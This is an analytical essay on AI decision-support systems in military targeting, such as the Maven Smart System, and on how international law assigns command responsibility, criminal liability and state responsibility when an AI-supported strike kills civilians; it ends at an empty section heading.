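# Command Responsibility and Accountability for AI-Supported Military Targeting

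## How targets are chosen, where AI enters, and what it means to answer for a strike

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and how. Analysts gather intelligence, propose objects or people as targets, check them against the law and the commander's orders, and pass them to someone with the authority to approve a strike. In targeting, an AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people assessments or recommendations about targets, while a human decides whether to attack. When a strike supported by such a system kills the wrong people, working out who must answer for it starts with establishing who decided what. The commander who gave the order, the operator who passed on the recommendation, the people who chose the data and configured the model, the supplier, or the state whose forces fired could be responsible.

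Computers have helped with this work for decades, mostly by following fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts them by function. Some describe past data by arranging it for a reader, others predict what an adversary will do or prescribe a course of action, and many do more than one of these things.

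### The targeting cycle

Armed forces run targeting as a repeating cycle, which countries divide up differently. The US doctrine manual *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides it into six phases, which overlap in practice. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, shows where AI now enters these phases. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how an Army corps developed the system, classes it as a decision-support system.

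The joint force commander, who leads the units of every service in an operation, starts the targeting cycle by setting objectives. The commander's guidance sets which kinds of target take priority, how staff must identify them, what actions are allowed against them, and who else may validate targets or approve the target list. AI plays little part at this stage so far. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, regard meaningful AI support here as still largely an aspiration, though wargaming software may shape objectives indirectly.

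The next step is target development, where most of the analytical work happens. Analysts start from a system, such as an air-defence network, and work down through its components to a single radar or runway. They open an electronic folder for each candidate target to hold the intelligence, planning and legal material. Folders go out of date, which became the central issue after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

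Before a candidate becomes a target, intelligence agencies may vet it. In this optional step, they comment on candidates that the commander thinks are easy to mischaracterise or likely to have civilian uses as well, but their comments do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that vetting exists to clarify the uncertainty about a target and "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". A board or similar body then validates the candidate by testing it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when forces may fire. Targets that pass go onto a list, with or without restrictions on how forces may attack them. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. The commander then approves a prioritised list of validated targets for a set period.

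AI is most visible in this phase. Maven uses computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, to scan satellite and drone imagery and highlight what an analyst should look at. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe its map as marking potential targets with yellow boxes and no-strike zones with blue ones. Other systems can flag people as potential targets because their movements and contacts resemble those of suspected fighters. Journalists have described Israel's Lavender as working this way.

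Once staff know the target, they work out which munition to use, and how many, to produce the damage the commander wants, a step called "weaponeering". Trained and certified staff also estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against carrying these estimates over from one situation to another, since small changes can invalidate them. Maven can recommend available weapons, and its users can compare several courses of action on the same screen where they found the target.

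Authorization is the decision, by a person with the authority to make it, that a target may be attacked. It is hard to place at a single moment because several people act in turn. A board validates the target, and the joint force commander approves the list. In the fourth phase, the commanders of the air, land or naval components then assign forces to the target, and someone still has to release the weapon. According to Probasco, Maven moves a case digitally from the intelligence analysts to the people choosing targets, on to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage.

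The assigned units plan the mission in detail and carry out the attack. AI can help them track the target and update its position. An exercise in the summer of 2020 illustrates the whole chain. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite images at an Army base in North Carolina and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed that the choice was correct, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

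The last step is combat assessment, in which staff judge what the attack achieved and whether to repeat it. Maven stores these assessments, and software can help produce them by comparing images from before and after the attack.

The process described so far is for planned, or deliberate, targeting. Forces also need to hit targets that turn up during an operation, usually within the current 24 hours, and doctrine calls this dynamic targeting. Some of these targets are already on a list but not scheduled; others are new. The steps shrink to find, fix (establish the location), track, target and engage, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) adds exploit and assess. On paper, the same standards of diligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know such a target in less detail, and they treat it as fully developed once the intelligence is sufficient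 for the operational and legal requirements. The joint force commander sets the priorities and ground rules for urgent targets in advance, and the component commanders set up procedures under them, so a good part of the decision about an urgent target is made before anyone detects it.

### What Maven combines, and how well it has worked

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrower job of sparing analysts from watching drone video. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had collected more than four million hours of it. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and infrared data, phone locations, social media analysis and the positions of friendly forces. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports more than 179 data feeds. The interface varies with a user's role and security clearance, so two people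 handling the same target may see different information.

The military's case for the system rests mainly on speed and staffing. Probasco found that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that helped develop the system, could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, if a cell of 20 did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

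Language models, which process and write text, have again increased the number of targets that can be processed. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Maven had integrated Anthropic's model Claude by March 2026. According to Manson, the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. These figures measure throughput, and we can't tell from them how many of the 5,000 were correct or which steps the language models perform. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, turned a detection into a workflow item with a few clicks, then moved to proposed courses of action and a choice of weapon.

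On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering officials to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a long-term programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. Many accounts describe the system as a formal programme since March, but the memo only set a deadline. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the change involved almost two dozen tasks, including moving oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office and moving the contracts to the Army. Feinberg allowed delays if a task would hurt delivery to the troops. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), written on 22 September, mentions the deadline but does not report that the Pentagon had met it. Part of the confusion comes from the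 similar name of the older Project Maven, which was already a program of record when *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) described the two separately. Meanwhile, the number of Maven Smart System users doubled from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran.

There is much less public evidence on accuracy, and it is old. Bloomberg published early test results in 2024, which the news platform Nordot relays. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. These results are not a reliable guide to the error rate of the system in use today. They also measure only how often the software misses a tank, not how often it mistakes a tractor or bus for one, which matters more for civilians.

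The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, was more optimistic in May 2024, claiming that the agency's models met or exceeded human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures without knowing the images and conditions behind each. Conditions clearly matter, since soldiers told Probasco that one algorithm's performance dropped when the weather shifted and that they got the developers to improve it. The repair is reassuring, but the drop may have gone unnoticed for a time.

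### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support in two ways. First, an autonomous weapon works only in the attack phase, whereas decision support can enter anywhere in the targeting cycle. Second, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas someone has to believe a decision-support system's mistake and act on it before anyone dies.

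The distinction is less clear when one machine can do both jobs. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements. This seems right, and it makes legal rules that attach to categories of equipment awkward to apply, because a change of setting could move a system from one category to the other.

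A similar problem arises even when the systems cannot fire automatically. Several decision-support systems can feed into one another, so that the person at the end judges a recommendation built from information that other software has already sorted and ranked. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the term "decision support" but decline to assume that the systems support anyone's judgement. How much weight a person's approval deserves in such a chain has to be established from the facts, whatever the software is called.

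### The three rules of attack

The same law governs a strike whether or not software proposed it. Its main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions as obligations, while disputing some details.

Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only against fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. If there is doubt about an object that civilians normally use, such as a house or a school, the protocol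 requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian. The United States objected to the same presumption in NATO's doctrine in 2021, arguing that it might demand more certainty than combat allows. In July 2023 the Pentagon moved some way towards the presumption, revising its own manual so that commanders must presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. The dispute matters for software because a recognition model produces confidence scores, and somebody has to choose the score at which a building appears on the screen as a potential target.

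Proportionality applies even when the target is a military objective. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the decision-maker could expect beforehand, so the death toll alone does not establish whether an attack was lawful. A program can estimate how many people are in a building at night, but someone still has to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive, because there is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage.

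Precautions in attack are the duties that put the other two rules into practice. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and they must warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. This wording covers planners as well as those who decide, so it applies to more of the targeting cycle than the final approval.

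### Five senses of answering for a strike

Suppose a decision-support system marks a warehouse on the edge of a town as an ammunition store because of truck traffic at night and an old database entry, but the building has held a relief agency's flour since the spring. An analyst accepts the mark, a board validates the target, a commander authorizes the strike, and the strike kills nine workers. Small changes to these facts show the differences between five ideas that people often call "responsibility".

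Moral responsibility means deserving blame. A person is morally responsible if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what was at stake. No court has to rule on it. Suppose an engineer at the supplier noticed weeks before the strike that the model scored almost any building with trucks at night as a depot, but kept quiet because a release was due. The military personnel involved then made every feasible check. The engineer intended no harm and has probably committed no crime. The state has arguably broken no rule either, though lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake excuses it. The engineer still deserves blame, even if the records are gone and no inquiry ever learns of the engineer's role.

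Criminal liability is a person's exposure to punishment for an offence, and for serious crimes it usually depends on a guilty mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilian objects requires that the attacker meant to direct the attack at them. An honest belief that the building held ammunition would normally defeat that charge. If the commander knows it holds flour and orders the strike anyway, she is liable from that moment, even if she wipes the logs and no prosecutor ever investigates. Her superiors might also be liable for failing to prevent or punish the crime, under the separate doctrine of command responsibility. Her state would be responsible too, because she serves in its forces. Criminal liability arises without state responsibility only when the attacker is someone like a rebel leader whom no state controls.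 It rarely arises without moral blame, since a person who knowingly bombs a food store nearly always deserves blame.

State responsibility is the state's own liability for breaching an international obligation, and the acts of its armed forces count as its acts. The state must stop the breach and make reparation, but no one goes to prison for it. Suppose a phone call would have exposed the old database entry, but no one made it because each of eight people reasonably thought it was someone else's job. All eight believed the site held ammunition, so there is no war crime, and perhaps none of them deserves much blame. The state still failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, so it owes the families compensation, even if it never explains itself and no court can make it pay.

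Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it, and to bear the consequences. It can fall on a person who did nothing wrong. Even if the commander in the warehouse case made every check available to her, she may still have to explain to a board of inquiry what she knew, and she may lose her post. If a software update has overwritten the logs, neither she nor the board will learn why the system marked the building. In his memo, Feinberg promises "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management" of Maven. Those lines apply to the officials who run the programme and would not establish who must explain a particular strike, or to whom.

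Traceability is the technical ability to follow an output back through the data, model version, settings and human actions that produced it. In a final version of the case, every record survives: the images, the confidence score, the date of the database entry, and the time, to the second, when the analyst clicked "accept". An engineer could reconstruct the recommendation in an afternoon, but the files are stored on a classified network, and no one with the power to judge the commander asks to see them.

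## Command responsibility and whether software can be a subordinate

If the commander in the warehouse case knew about the flour, her general can also go to prison for the strike, even if he never ordered it. He is liable if he had control over her, knew or had reason to know what she was doing, and neither stopped nor punished her. This is command responsibility, which lawyers also call superior responsibility because it covers civilian leaders too.

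Superiors are separately liable for their own orders. If the general orders the strike himself, the prosecutor has to prove the order and his own guilty mind, and his supervision of others is irrelevant. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) note in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that a court which finds both kinds of liability for the same conduct convicts on the direct one and treats the accused's rank as a reason for a heavier sentence. Spadaro (2023) writes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that prosecutors have often turned to command responsibility when they could not prove that a leader took a direct part. Command responsibility is attractive for AI-supported targeting because senior officers decide to field a system and approve its settings, then leave the individual strikes to others.

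### Four elements and three texts

Courts usually list control, knowledge and failure to act as the three elements of command responsibility. The subordinate's crime is a fourth element, and it causes the most difficulty when software is involved.

The superior must have effective control over whoever commits the crime, meaning the actual ability to prevent or punish it. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own armed force, trial judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) listed signs of such control, including the power to give orders and have them obeyed, to promote, remove or discipline people, to send troops into combat and withdraw them, and to control weapons, communications and money.

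A superior is liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime or is about to, because the superior's liability derives from that crime. The subordinate need not fire the weapon, since helping with someone else's crime also counts.

The superior must also have known of the crime, or had enough reason to know, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish it. The duties to prevent and to punish are distinct (Coco, 2026, *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*), so failing at either is enough. A general who lets a massacre happen cannot undo that failure by court-martialling the killers afterwards.

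The three main texts word these elements differently.

| | Additional Protocol I (1977), Articles 86 and 87 | Statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal (1993), Article 7(3) | Rome Statute (1998), Article 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose crimes | Members of the armed forces under command, and "other persons under their control" | "A subordinate" | "Forces" or "subordinates" under effective control |
| Knowledge | Knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude it | Knew or "had reason to know" | Military: knew or "should have known". Civilian: knew, or consciously disregarded clear information |
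| Measures | All feasible measures to prevent or repress | Necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish | All necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress, or to refer the matter to the authorities |
| Link to the crime | None stated | None stated | The crime happened "as a result of" the failure to exercise control properly |

The protocol mainly sets out what states must require of their commanders, so Article 87 also covers teaching troops the law and reporting breaches. The two statutes define when a court may convict. Only the Rome Statute uses the words "should have known", which seem to require a military commander to inquire more actively than the other two texts do. It is also the only one whose wording suggests that the superior's failure must have helped cause the crime.

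### What the cases settled

The first major command responsibility case, and still the most disputed, was that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita. He commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, while his troops massacred civilians in Manila and killed prisoners of war. An American military commission sentenced him to death. *Command Responsibility in Military AI Contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) recounts that prosecutors presented no evidence that he had ordered the violence or known about it, and that he blamed broken communications for his loss of control. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946, over two dissents. It accepted that a commander has a duty to take the measures within his power to control his troops, but it did not review whether the evidence showed that Yamashita had such power. The case established that failing to control troops can be a crime,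 but left open whether a commander is guilty if he neither knew of the crimes nor could have stopped them. Under the later texts, such a commander is in effect not guilty.

The Yugoslavia tribunal defined control in the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić because he ran the camp, whatever his formal position. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated and supplied forces in the area, because he had no command over the camp. In 2001, the appeals judges rejected the prosecution's argument that substantial influence over the perpetrators should be enough. They also held that a superior "had reason to know" only if information available to him would have put him on notice, whether or not he had read it. Failing to seek information was not in itself a crime.

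In Hadžihasanović, a case about Bosnian army officers, the appeal judges held in 2003, by three votes to two, that a commander is not liable for crimes his subordinates committed before he took command. The dissenters thought this would leave some crimes for which neither the earlier nor the later commander was liable. Other judges of the tribunal later agreed with them but did not overturn the ruling. In 2008 the appeal judges in the same case found that Enver Hadžihasanović had no effective control over a unit of foreign volunteers, because his corps could have stopped the unit only by attacking it as an enemy.

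In 2016 the ICC convicted Bemba under the Rome Statute for crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had misjudged what was reasonable for a commander whose troops were fighting in another country, and it warned against using hindsight to list everything he might have done. The acquittal did not change the definition of effective control. It also did not settle whether the superior's failure must have contributed to the crimes, which Coco describes as still controversial. It did not clarify how far "should have known" extends, because the trial judges had found that Bemba actually knew.

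### The case for "digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to stretch this doctrine over decision-support systems. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that propose people and buildings as targets. They reject strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault, and they see little hope for a new treaty, because states are reluctant to accept binding rules and reopening the Geneva Conventions could weaken them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

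1. People who rely on a targeting system often lack the intent or knowledge that war crimes normally require. An operator who kills civilians on a false recommendation meant to hit a fighter.
2. Command responsibility has a lower threshold, because it also reaches a commander who should have known.
3. A decision-support system is more than a weapon. It is "a decision-shaping actor within the chain of command", so a commander's relation to it resembles the relation to human staff.
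4. The commander's duties therefore carry over. Training a subordinate becomes designing, testing and updating the system, and intervening becomes monitoring and overriding it. Discipline falls on the human beings behind the system, since nobody can discipline software.
5. Control over the system is spread among many people. Those who choose the training data, set the thresholds, buy the system or operate it each command one layer of it, so developers, procurement officers and operators can all count as commanders.

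The conclusion is that courts can convict any of these people by applying existing law flexibly, without a new treaty or legal personality for the software. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) likewise argues that forms of liability made for human agents must evolve.

Before this proposal, Buchan and Tsagourias had compared autonomous cyber weapons, which choose their own targets in computer networks, to soldiers. They argue that both make independent decisions within limits set by a system of command. They accept that a commander controls soldiers through people and institutions and controls software technically, but they don't think this difference changes the relationship.

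This argument has some merit. Mucić's conviction shows that courts look at who actually held power, regardless of formal position, and a person who sets a threshold can affect more strikes than a captain in the field. Scharf and Bazzy are also right that a commander may not simply accept a subordinate's report, and that the same should apply to a model's output. But their argument has problems when it treats these points as grounds for a conviction.

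### No crime, no punishment, no command

Command responsibility requires that somebody committed an underlying crime, and a model cannot commit a war crime because it has no intent. Scharf and Bazzy cite Acquaviva (2023), in *Crimes without Humanity*, for the related worry that Article 28 of the Rome Statute is designed around human beings and may leave a gap when a machine causes harm. They do not answer him directly. Their closest reply is to suggest that courts treat the system as an "unindicted" co-perpetrator, which would avoid recognizing it as a legal person. But even when soldiers are not charged, prosecutors must prove that they committed a crime in order to convict their commander. Calling the system "unindicted" does not supply that crime, and Scharf and Bazzy make their position harder by accepting that AI lacks the capacity for agency or intent.

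The lower "should have known" threshold in Article 28 doesn't help either, because it refers to the subordinates' crimes. It does not criminalize failing to notice that a recommendation was wrong.

Buchan and Tsagourias address this problem by arguing, as Spadaro reports, that command responsibility requires only the outward act of the crime. A soldier with a serious mental disorder may have an excuse for shooting civilians, but the shooting is still unlawful, and a superior who could have prevented it may still be liable. They would treat a weapon that attacks civilians the same way. Spadaro answers that an excuse covers exceptional circumstances, while a machine can never form a guilty mind. I think she is right, and Buchan and Tsagourias's argument is even weaker for decision-support systems, because an autonomous weapon carries out the attack itself, while a system that only recommends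 targets leaves the outward act to a human.

Punishment is also a problem, because a commander cannot discipline a model or hand it to a prosecutor. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or deactivating it serves any of the purposes of punishment, such as retribution or deterrence. Scharf and Bazzy reply that the responsible person should be disciplined, and that investigators would identify that person by analysing the system's records. That is sensible, but it makes the person, rather than the software, the subordinate.

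Spadaro goes further, arguing that a superior who can never punish has no effective control. This seems less secure to me, because courts define effective control as the ability to prevent *or* repress crimes, and a commander who can switch a system off can prevent many of them. But the 2008 Hadžihasanović ruling suggests that the power to stop a unit by force is not command over it. Spadaro's more basic point, that control over a tool differs in kind from control over people, doesn't depend on how one reads the definition of effective control.

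The claim that everyone who shaped the system commands part of it conflicts with the Čelebići judgment. Scharf and Bazzy write that "responsibility must follow influence", but the appeal judges held that influence is insufficient. A procurement officer who signed a contract two years before a strike can't stop the strike or punish the analyst, and she may no longer have access to the system. A developer can release a correction but cannot give orders to soldiers. Both look more like Delalić, who supplied and coordinated, than like Mucić. Including operators is even odder, because counting them as commanders along with programmers and buyers leaves the software as the only subordinate, even though an operator is near the bottom of the military hierarchy.

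Scharf and Bazzy answer that the chain of command now runs through a diffuse network of people as well as through ranks. That is a fair description of modern targeting, but such a network doesn't meet the test of effective control they cite, which is the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Developers may be liable as accomplices, but that is a different doctrine with its own requirements. A manager at a supplier could be a superior in the ordinary sense, but only over her own engineers. For her to be responsible, as Spadaro points out, one of those engineers would first have to commit a war crime, with a link to the armed conflict and a causal connection between the engineer's work and the harm.

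A defendant would also object to Scharf and Bazzy's description of the software as "analogous" to a subordinate, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Lawyers can argue over whether that ban also covers forms of liability, but it makes it harder for judges to quietly adapt the law than the proposal suggests.

Oimann and Salatino, writing about autonomous weapons, find the theory of command responsibility for artificial subordinates plausible, but psychological research gives them some worries. They discuss a study in which Kneer and Christen asked people in Japan, Germany and the United States to judge a war crime that followed when a commander sent out either an autonomous weapon or a human pilot. German and American participants held the commander more responsible if he had sent the machine, while Japanese participants held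 him equally responsible in both cases. Yet people blamed the commander who sent the machine less than they blamed a human pilot who did the same harm. Oimann and Salatino infer that some of the responsibility is not transferred from the machine to the commander.

Oimann and Salatino also describe experiments in which Caspar and colleagues had volunteers order one another to give a third person painful shocks. The researchers measured each person's sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an act, by asking how much time seemed to pass between the act and its result. A shorter interval indicates a stronger sense. It weakened both in those who gave orders and in those who obeyed. Oimann and Salatino fear that calling software a subordinate will weaken it further by giving superiors something to blame, which they call "strategic moral scapegoating".

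These findings come from laboratory experiments on volunteers, and they are mixed. In a later experiment by the same group, people who gave orders to a robot rated themselves as more responsible than people who gave orders to a human. Oimann and Salatino accept that feelings do not decide guilt, and that courts rightly convict commanders who feel none. They conclude that their concerns call for caution but do not rule out treating software as a subordinate. I take the scapegoating risk seriously for a different reason, which is that a "digital subordinate" gives a commander's defence lawyer an easy way to blame the software.

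### The commander's duties as a standard

A more modest proposal keeps the commander's duties and drops the claim that software is a subordinate. Miller (2021), writing as a US Army lawyer in *Command Responsibility*, addresses the dispute over "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, a phrase that the American delegation to the UN talks dismissed as ambiguous. He defines it as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. Commanders have always controlled the operation rather than every pull of a trigger, so a weapon must let them do three things: understand what it can and cannot do and explain this to their troops, limit at least the time and place of its use, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

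Miller illustrates this with an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. The commander can confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and close the road while the weapon operates. Nearer the towns, she may need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as places where it must not fire. Inside the towns, if the weapon can't tell a tank from a lorry, she needs a person to supervise each attack. Because the enemy may jam the link to that person, she must be able to decide beforehand whether the weapon continues or stops when it loses contact.

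Spadaro objects to treating software as a subordinate, but she arrives at much the same list. Courts have said that preventing crimes can mean training troops in the law, obtaining reports that operations were lawful, giving orders to correct bad practice, and planning operations to lower the risk of crimes. She argues that for an autonomous weapon, operators must know how it works, how it fails and how to turn it off, and the commander must understand it well enough to judge whether its use is lawful. After a failure, the commander may have to take the system out of service until it is fixed.

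The standard transfers well to decision support, although the limits differ. Time and place matter less than the maximum age of the data, the kinds of target the system may propose, the score a building needs before it appears on the screen, and the number of recommendations one analyst has to handle in an hour. A commander can set or demand all of these limits without deciding whether the software is a subordinate.

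Miller writes that a commander who fails to take the necessary measures may be criminally liable, but enforcement is the weak point, because a prosecutor cannot rely on command responsibility if no subordinate has committed a crime. Spadaro more carefully separates the duty to prevent subordinates' crimes from the duty to take precautions in attack. She notes that breaching the duty to take precautions engages state responsibility but is not itself an international crime.

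Coco notes that some commentators would treat a superior's failure to act as a separate offence, dereliction of duty, which could also cover AI systems. He thinks international law would need to develop considerably before it could recognise such an offence. National military law often already does. American service members, for example, can be charged with dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

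### An inherited model

Suppose a brigade commander lowers the minimum score for listing a building as a potential target from 80 to 60 before an offensive, and turns off a filter that hides old database entries. A new colonel takes command of the brigade on Monday. On Thursday, an analyst forwards a building with a score of 64, and the colonel's deputy approves a strike that kills a family.

Taking over the settings does not make the colonel liable for earlier crimes. If analysts had knowingly passed civilian homes on as targets before Monday to fill a quota, she would not be liable under the 2003 Hadžihasanović ruling for failing to punish them. The wording of Article 28 is consistent with that result because it ties the crimes to the superior's own failure of control. Her predecessor would be liable if he had known. If he found out only after he had left, perhaps nobody would be liable,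 which is the gap that worried the dissenting judges.

If the analysts were still doing this on Thursday, her responsibility depends on what she had reason to know. A handover note that recorded complaints about them would put her on notice under the Čelebići standard, even if she never opened it. Without a note or any other warning, she would probably not be liable under that standard. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor could argue that she should have asked what she was taking over, though after Bemba the judges would have to consider what was realistic in three days.

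If the analysts acted in good faith, there is no crime to attribute to her. The "digital subordinates" theory would make her the system's superior from Monday, alongside her predecessor, the developer and the buyer, but it has no rule for dividing the blame among them. Miller's standard is more useful to her because it gives her a first task, which is to find out how the system behaves with these settings and restrict its use until she knows.

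The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes the same predicament, in which Australian commanders exercise "command responsibility" for AI-derived target recommendations that they did not produce. The phrase seems to mean answering for one's command in general, not liability for a subordinate's crime. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch security think tank HCSS, warns states about this kind of departure from the criminal law meaning. The looser usage is harmless in training, but it could lead a colonel to think that she is criminally liable for every bad recommendation, or lead the public to think that someone is always criminally liable for one.

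### An innocent approval

In the other case, a captain approves a strike on a house that the system has marked as a rocket workshop. He makes every check the procedure requires, but none reveals that the model has matched the intelligence to the wrong address. The strike kills six civilians. The captain intended to attack a workshop, so he has not committed the war crime of attacking civilians, and his colonel cannot be liable as his superior. The state may still have breached its duty to take precautions.

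*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, defends the view that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap of this kind. It disputes Heller's objection, which rests on comparing machine mistakes with human ones. The comparison has some force for this captain, because the result would be the same if an honest informant had given him the wrong address. But a faulty matching rule can repeat the mistake across hundreds of addresses before anyone notices.

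Now suppose the colonel had known for three weeks that the system was mixing up addresses and did not tell the captain. The colonel still is not liable under command responsibility, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and the captain, whom the colonel left unaware of the problem, committed none.

The colonel may still be liable, because the Rome Statute also punishes a person who commits a crime *through* someone else, whether or not that other person is guilty. But this is liability for the colonel's own crime, so the prosecutor must prove that the colonel himself had intent or knowledge, and the ICC's appeal judges have interpreted knowledge of a future event to mean virtual certainty that it will happen. If the system gets one address in thirty wrong, the colonel can say that he was far from certain that this one was wrong.

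The colonel's position would change if he warned the captain and they both kept using the system. Spadaro argues that after a first malfunction the superior and the operator are both on notice. An operator who keeps approving strikes might then have the guilty mind that some war crimes require, and the superior who let him continue could be liable for failing to stop him. Warning the captain is plainly the right thing to do, but it increases the colonel's own exposure to liability if he keeps using the system, which gives him a reason not to do it.

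The idea of a digital subordinate is most appealing here, because command responsibility would then cover the silent colonel. An offence of dereliction would also cover him, and the prosecutor would need to prove only that he had a duty to act on the fault, knew about it, and kept the system running.

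## When relying on an algorithmic assessment is a commander's own fault

The captain who approved the strike on the wrong house committed no war crime, because nothing warned him of the mistake. Other commanders will approve a strike despite some warning, such as hearing that the system gets one target in ten wrong or that nobody has tested it in this city. Whether that is a crime or only bad judgment depends on the state of mind the law requires, and international courts have differed on what that is.

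### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Attacking civilians or civilian objects is a war crime under the Rome Statute only if the attacker means to direct the attack at them. Article 30, which sets the default mental element for the statute's crimes, requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to bring it about or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. He knows a fact, such as that the man in the car is a taxi driver, if he is aware of it.

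Suppose a commander is watching a bus on a drone feed. If she knows it is full of commuters and orders a strike to kill them, she has the required intent. If she thinks it probably carries fighters, realises it may well carry commuters, and fires without finding out, she is reckless. If she never considers that it may carry commuters, though any competent officer would, she is negligent. Negligence is not enough for this crime at either the ICC or the Yugoslavia tribunal, but whether recklessness is enough is disputed.

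Additional Protocol I condemns "wilfully" attacking civilians. According to Ohlin's *The Combatant's Stance* (2016), the Red Cross commentary on the protocol treats an attacker as acting wilfully if he accepts that a result may happen, even if he is not certain that it will. The Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges followed this reading in 2003 when they convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor had already described the mental element of unlawful attack as "intention or recklessness, not simple negligence".

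Whether the ICC could convict on recklessness is unsettled. Ohlin traces part of the disagreement to legal training. Lawyers from civil-law countries such as Germany learn to treat *dolus eventualis*, roughly the decision to go ahead despite a recognised risk, as a kind of intent, so some of them think Article 30 covers it. Common-law lawyers tend to count purpose and knowledge as intent, but not recklessness. Others rely on the article's opening words, "unless otherwise provided", which might allow a lower standard where another rule sets one. The court has leaned towards the stricter view with its appeal judges' test of virtual certainty. Bo, the international lawyer who wrote the 2025 reply to Heller, also cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that crimes of unlawful attack require direct intent. On that view, the ICC would have to acquit a reckless commander whom the Yugoslavia tribunal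 could have convicted.

Ohlin thinks it would be wrong to acquit a reckless commander, but also wrong to convict her of the same offence as someone who executes prisoners. National law has manslaughter for people who kill recklessly, but international criminal law has no equivalent. He considers convicting her as an accomplice, which would reflect her lesser guilt, but an accomplice needs a principal offender and a machine can't be one. He also suggests a new offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Ohlin is writing about autonomous weapons, but with decision support there is also no principal offender if everyone else in the chain acted in good faith, so only the new offence would change the outcome.

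### Honest mistakes and the Rendulic rule

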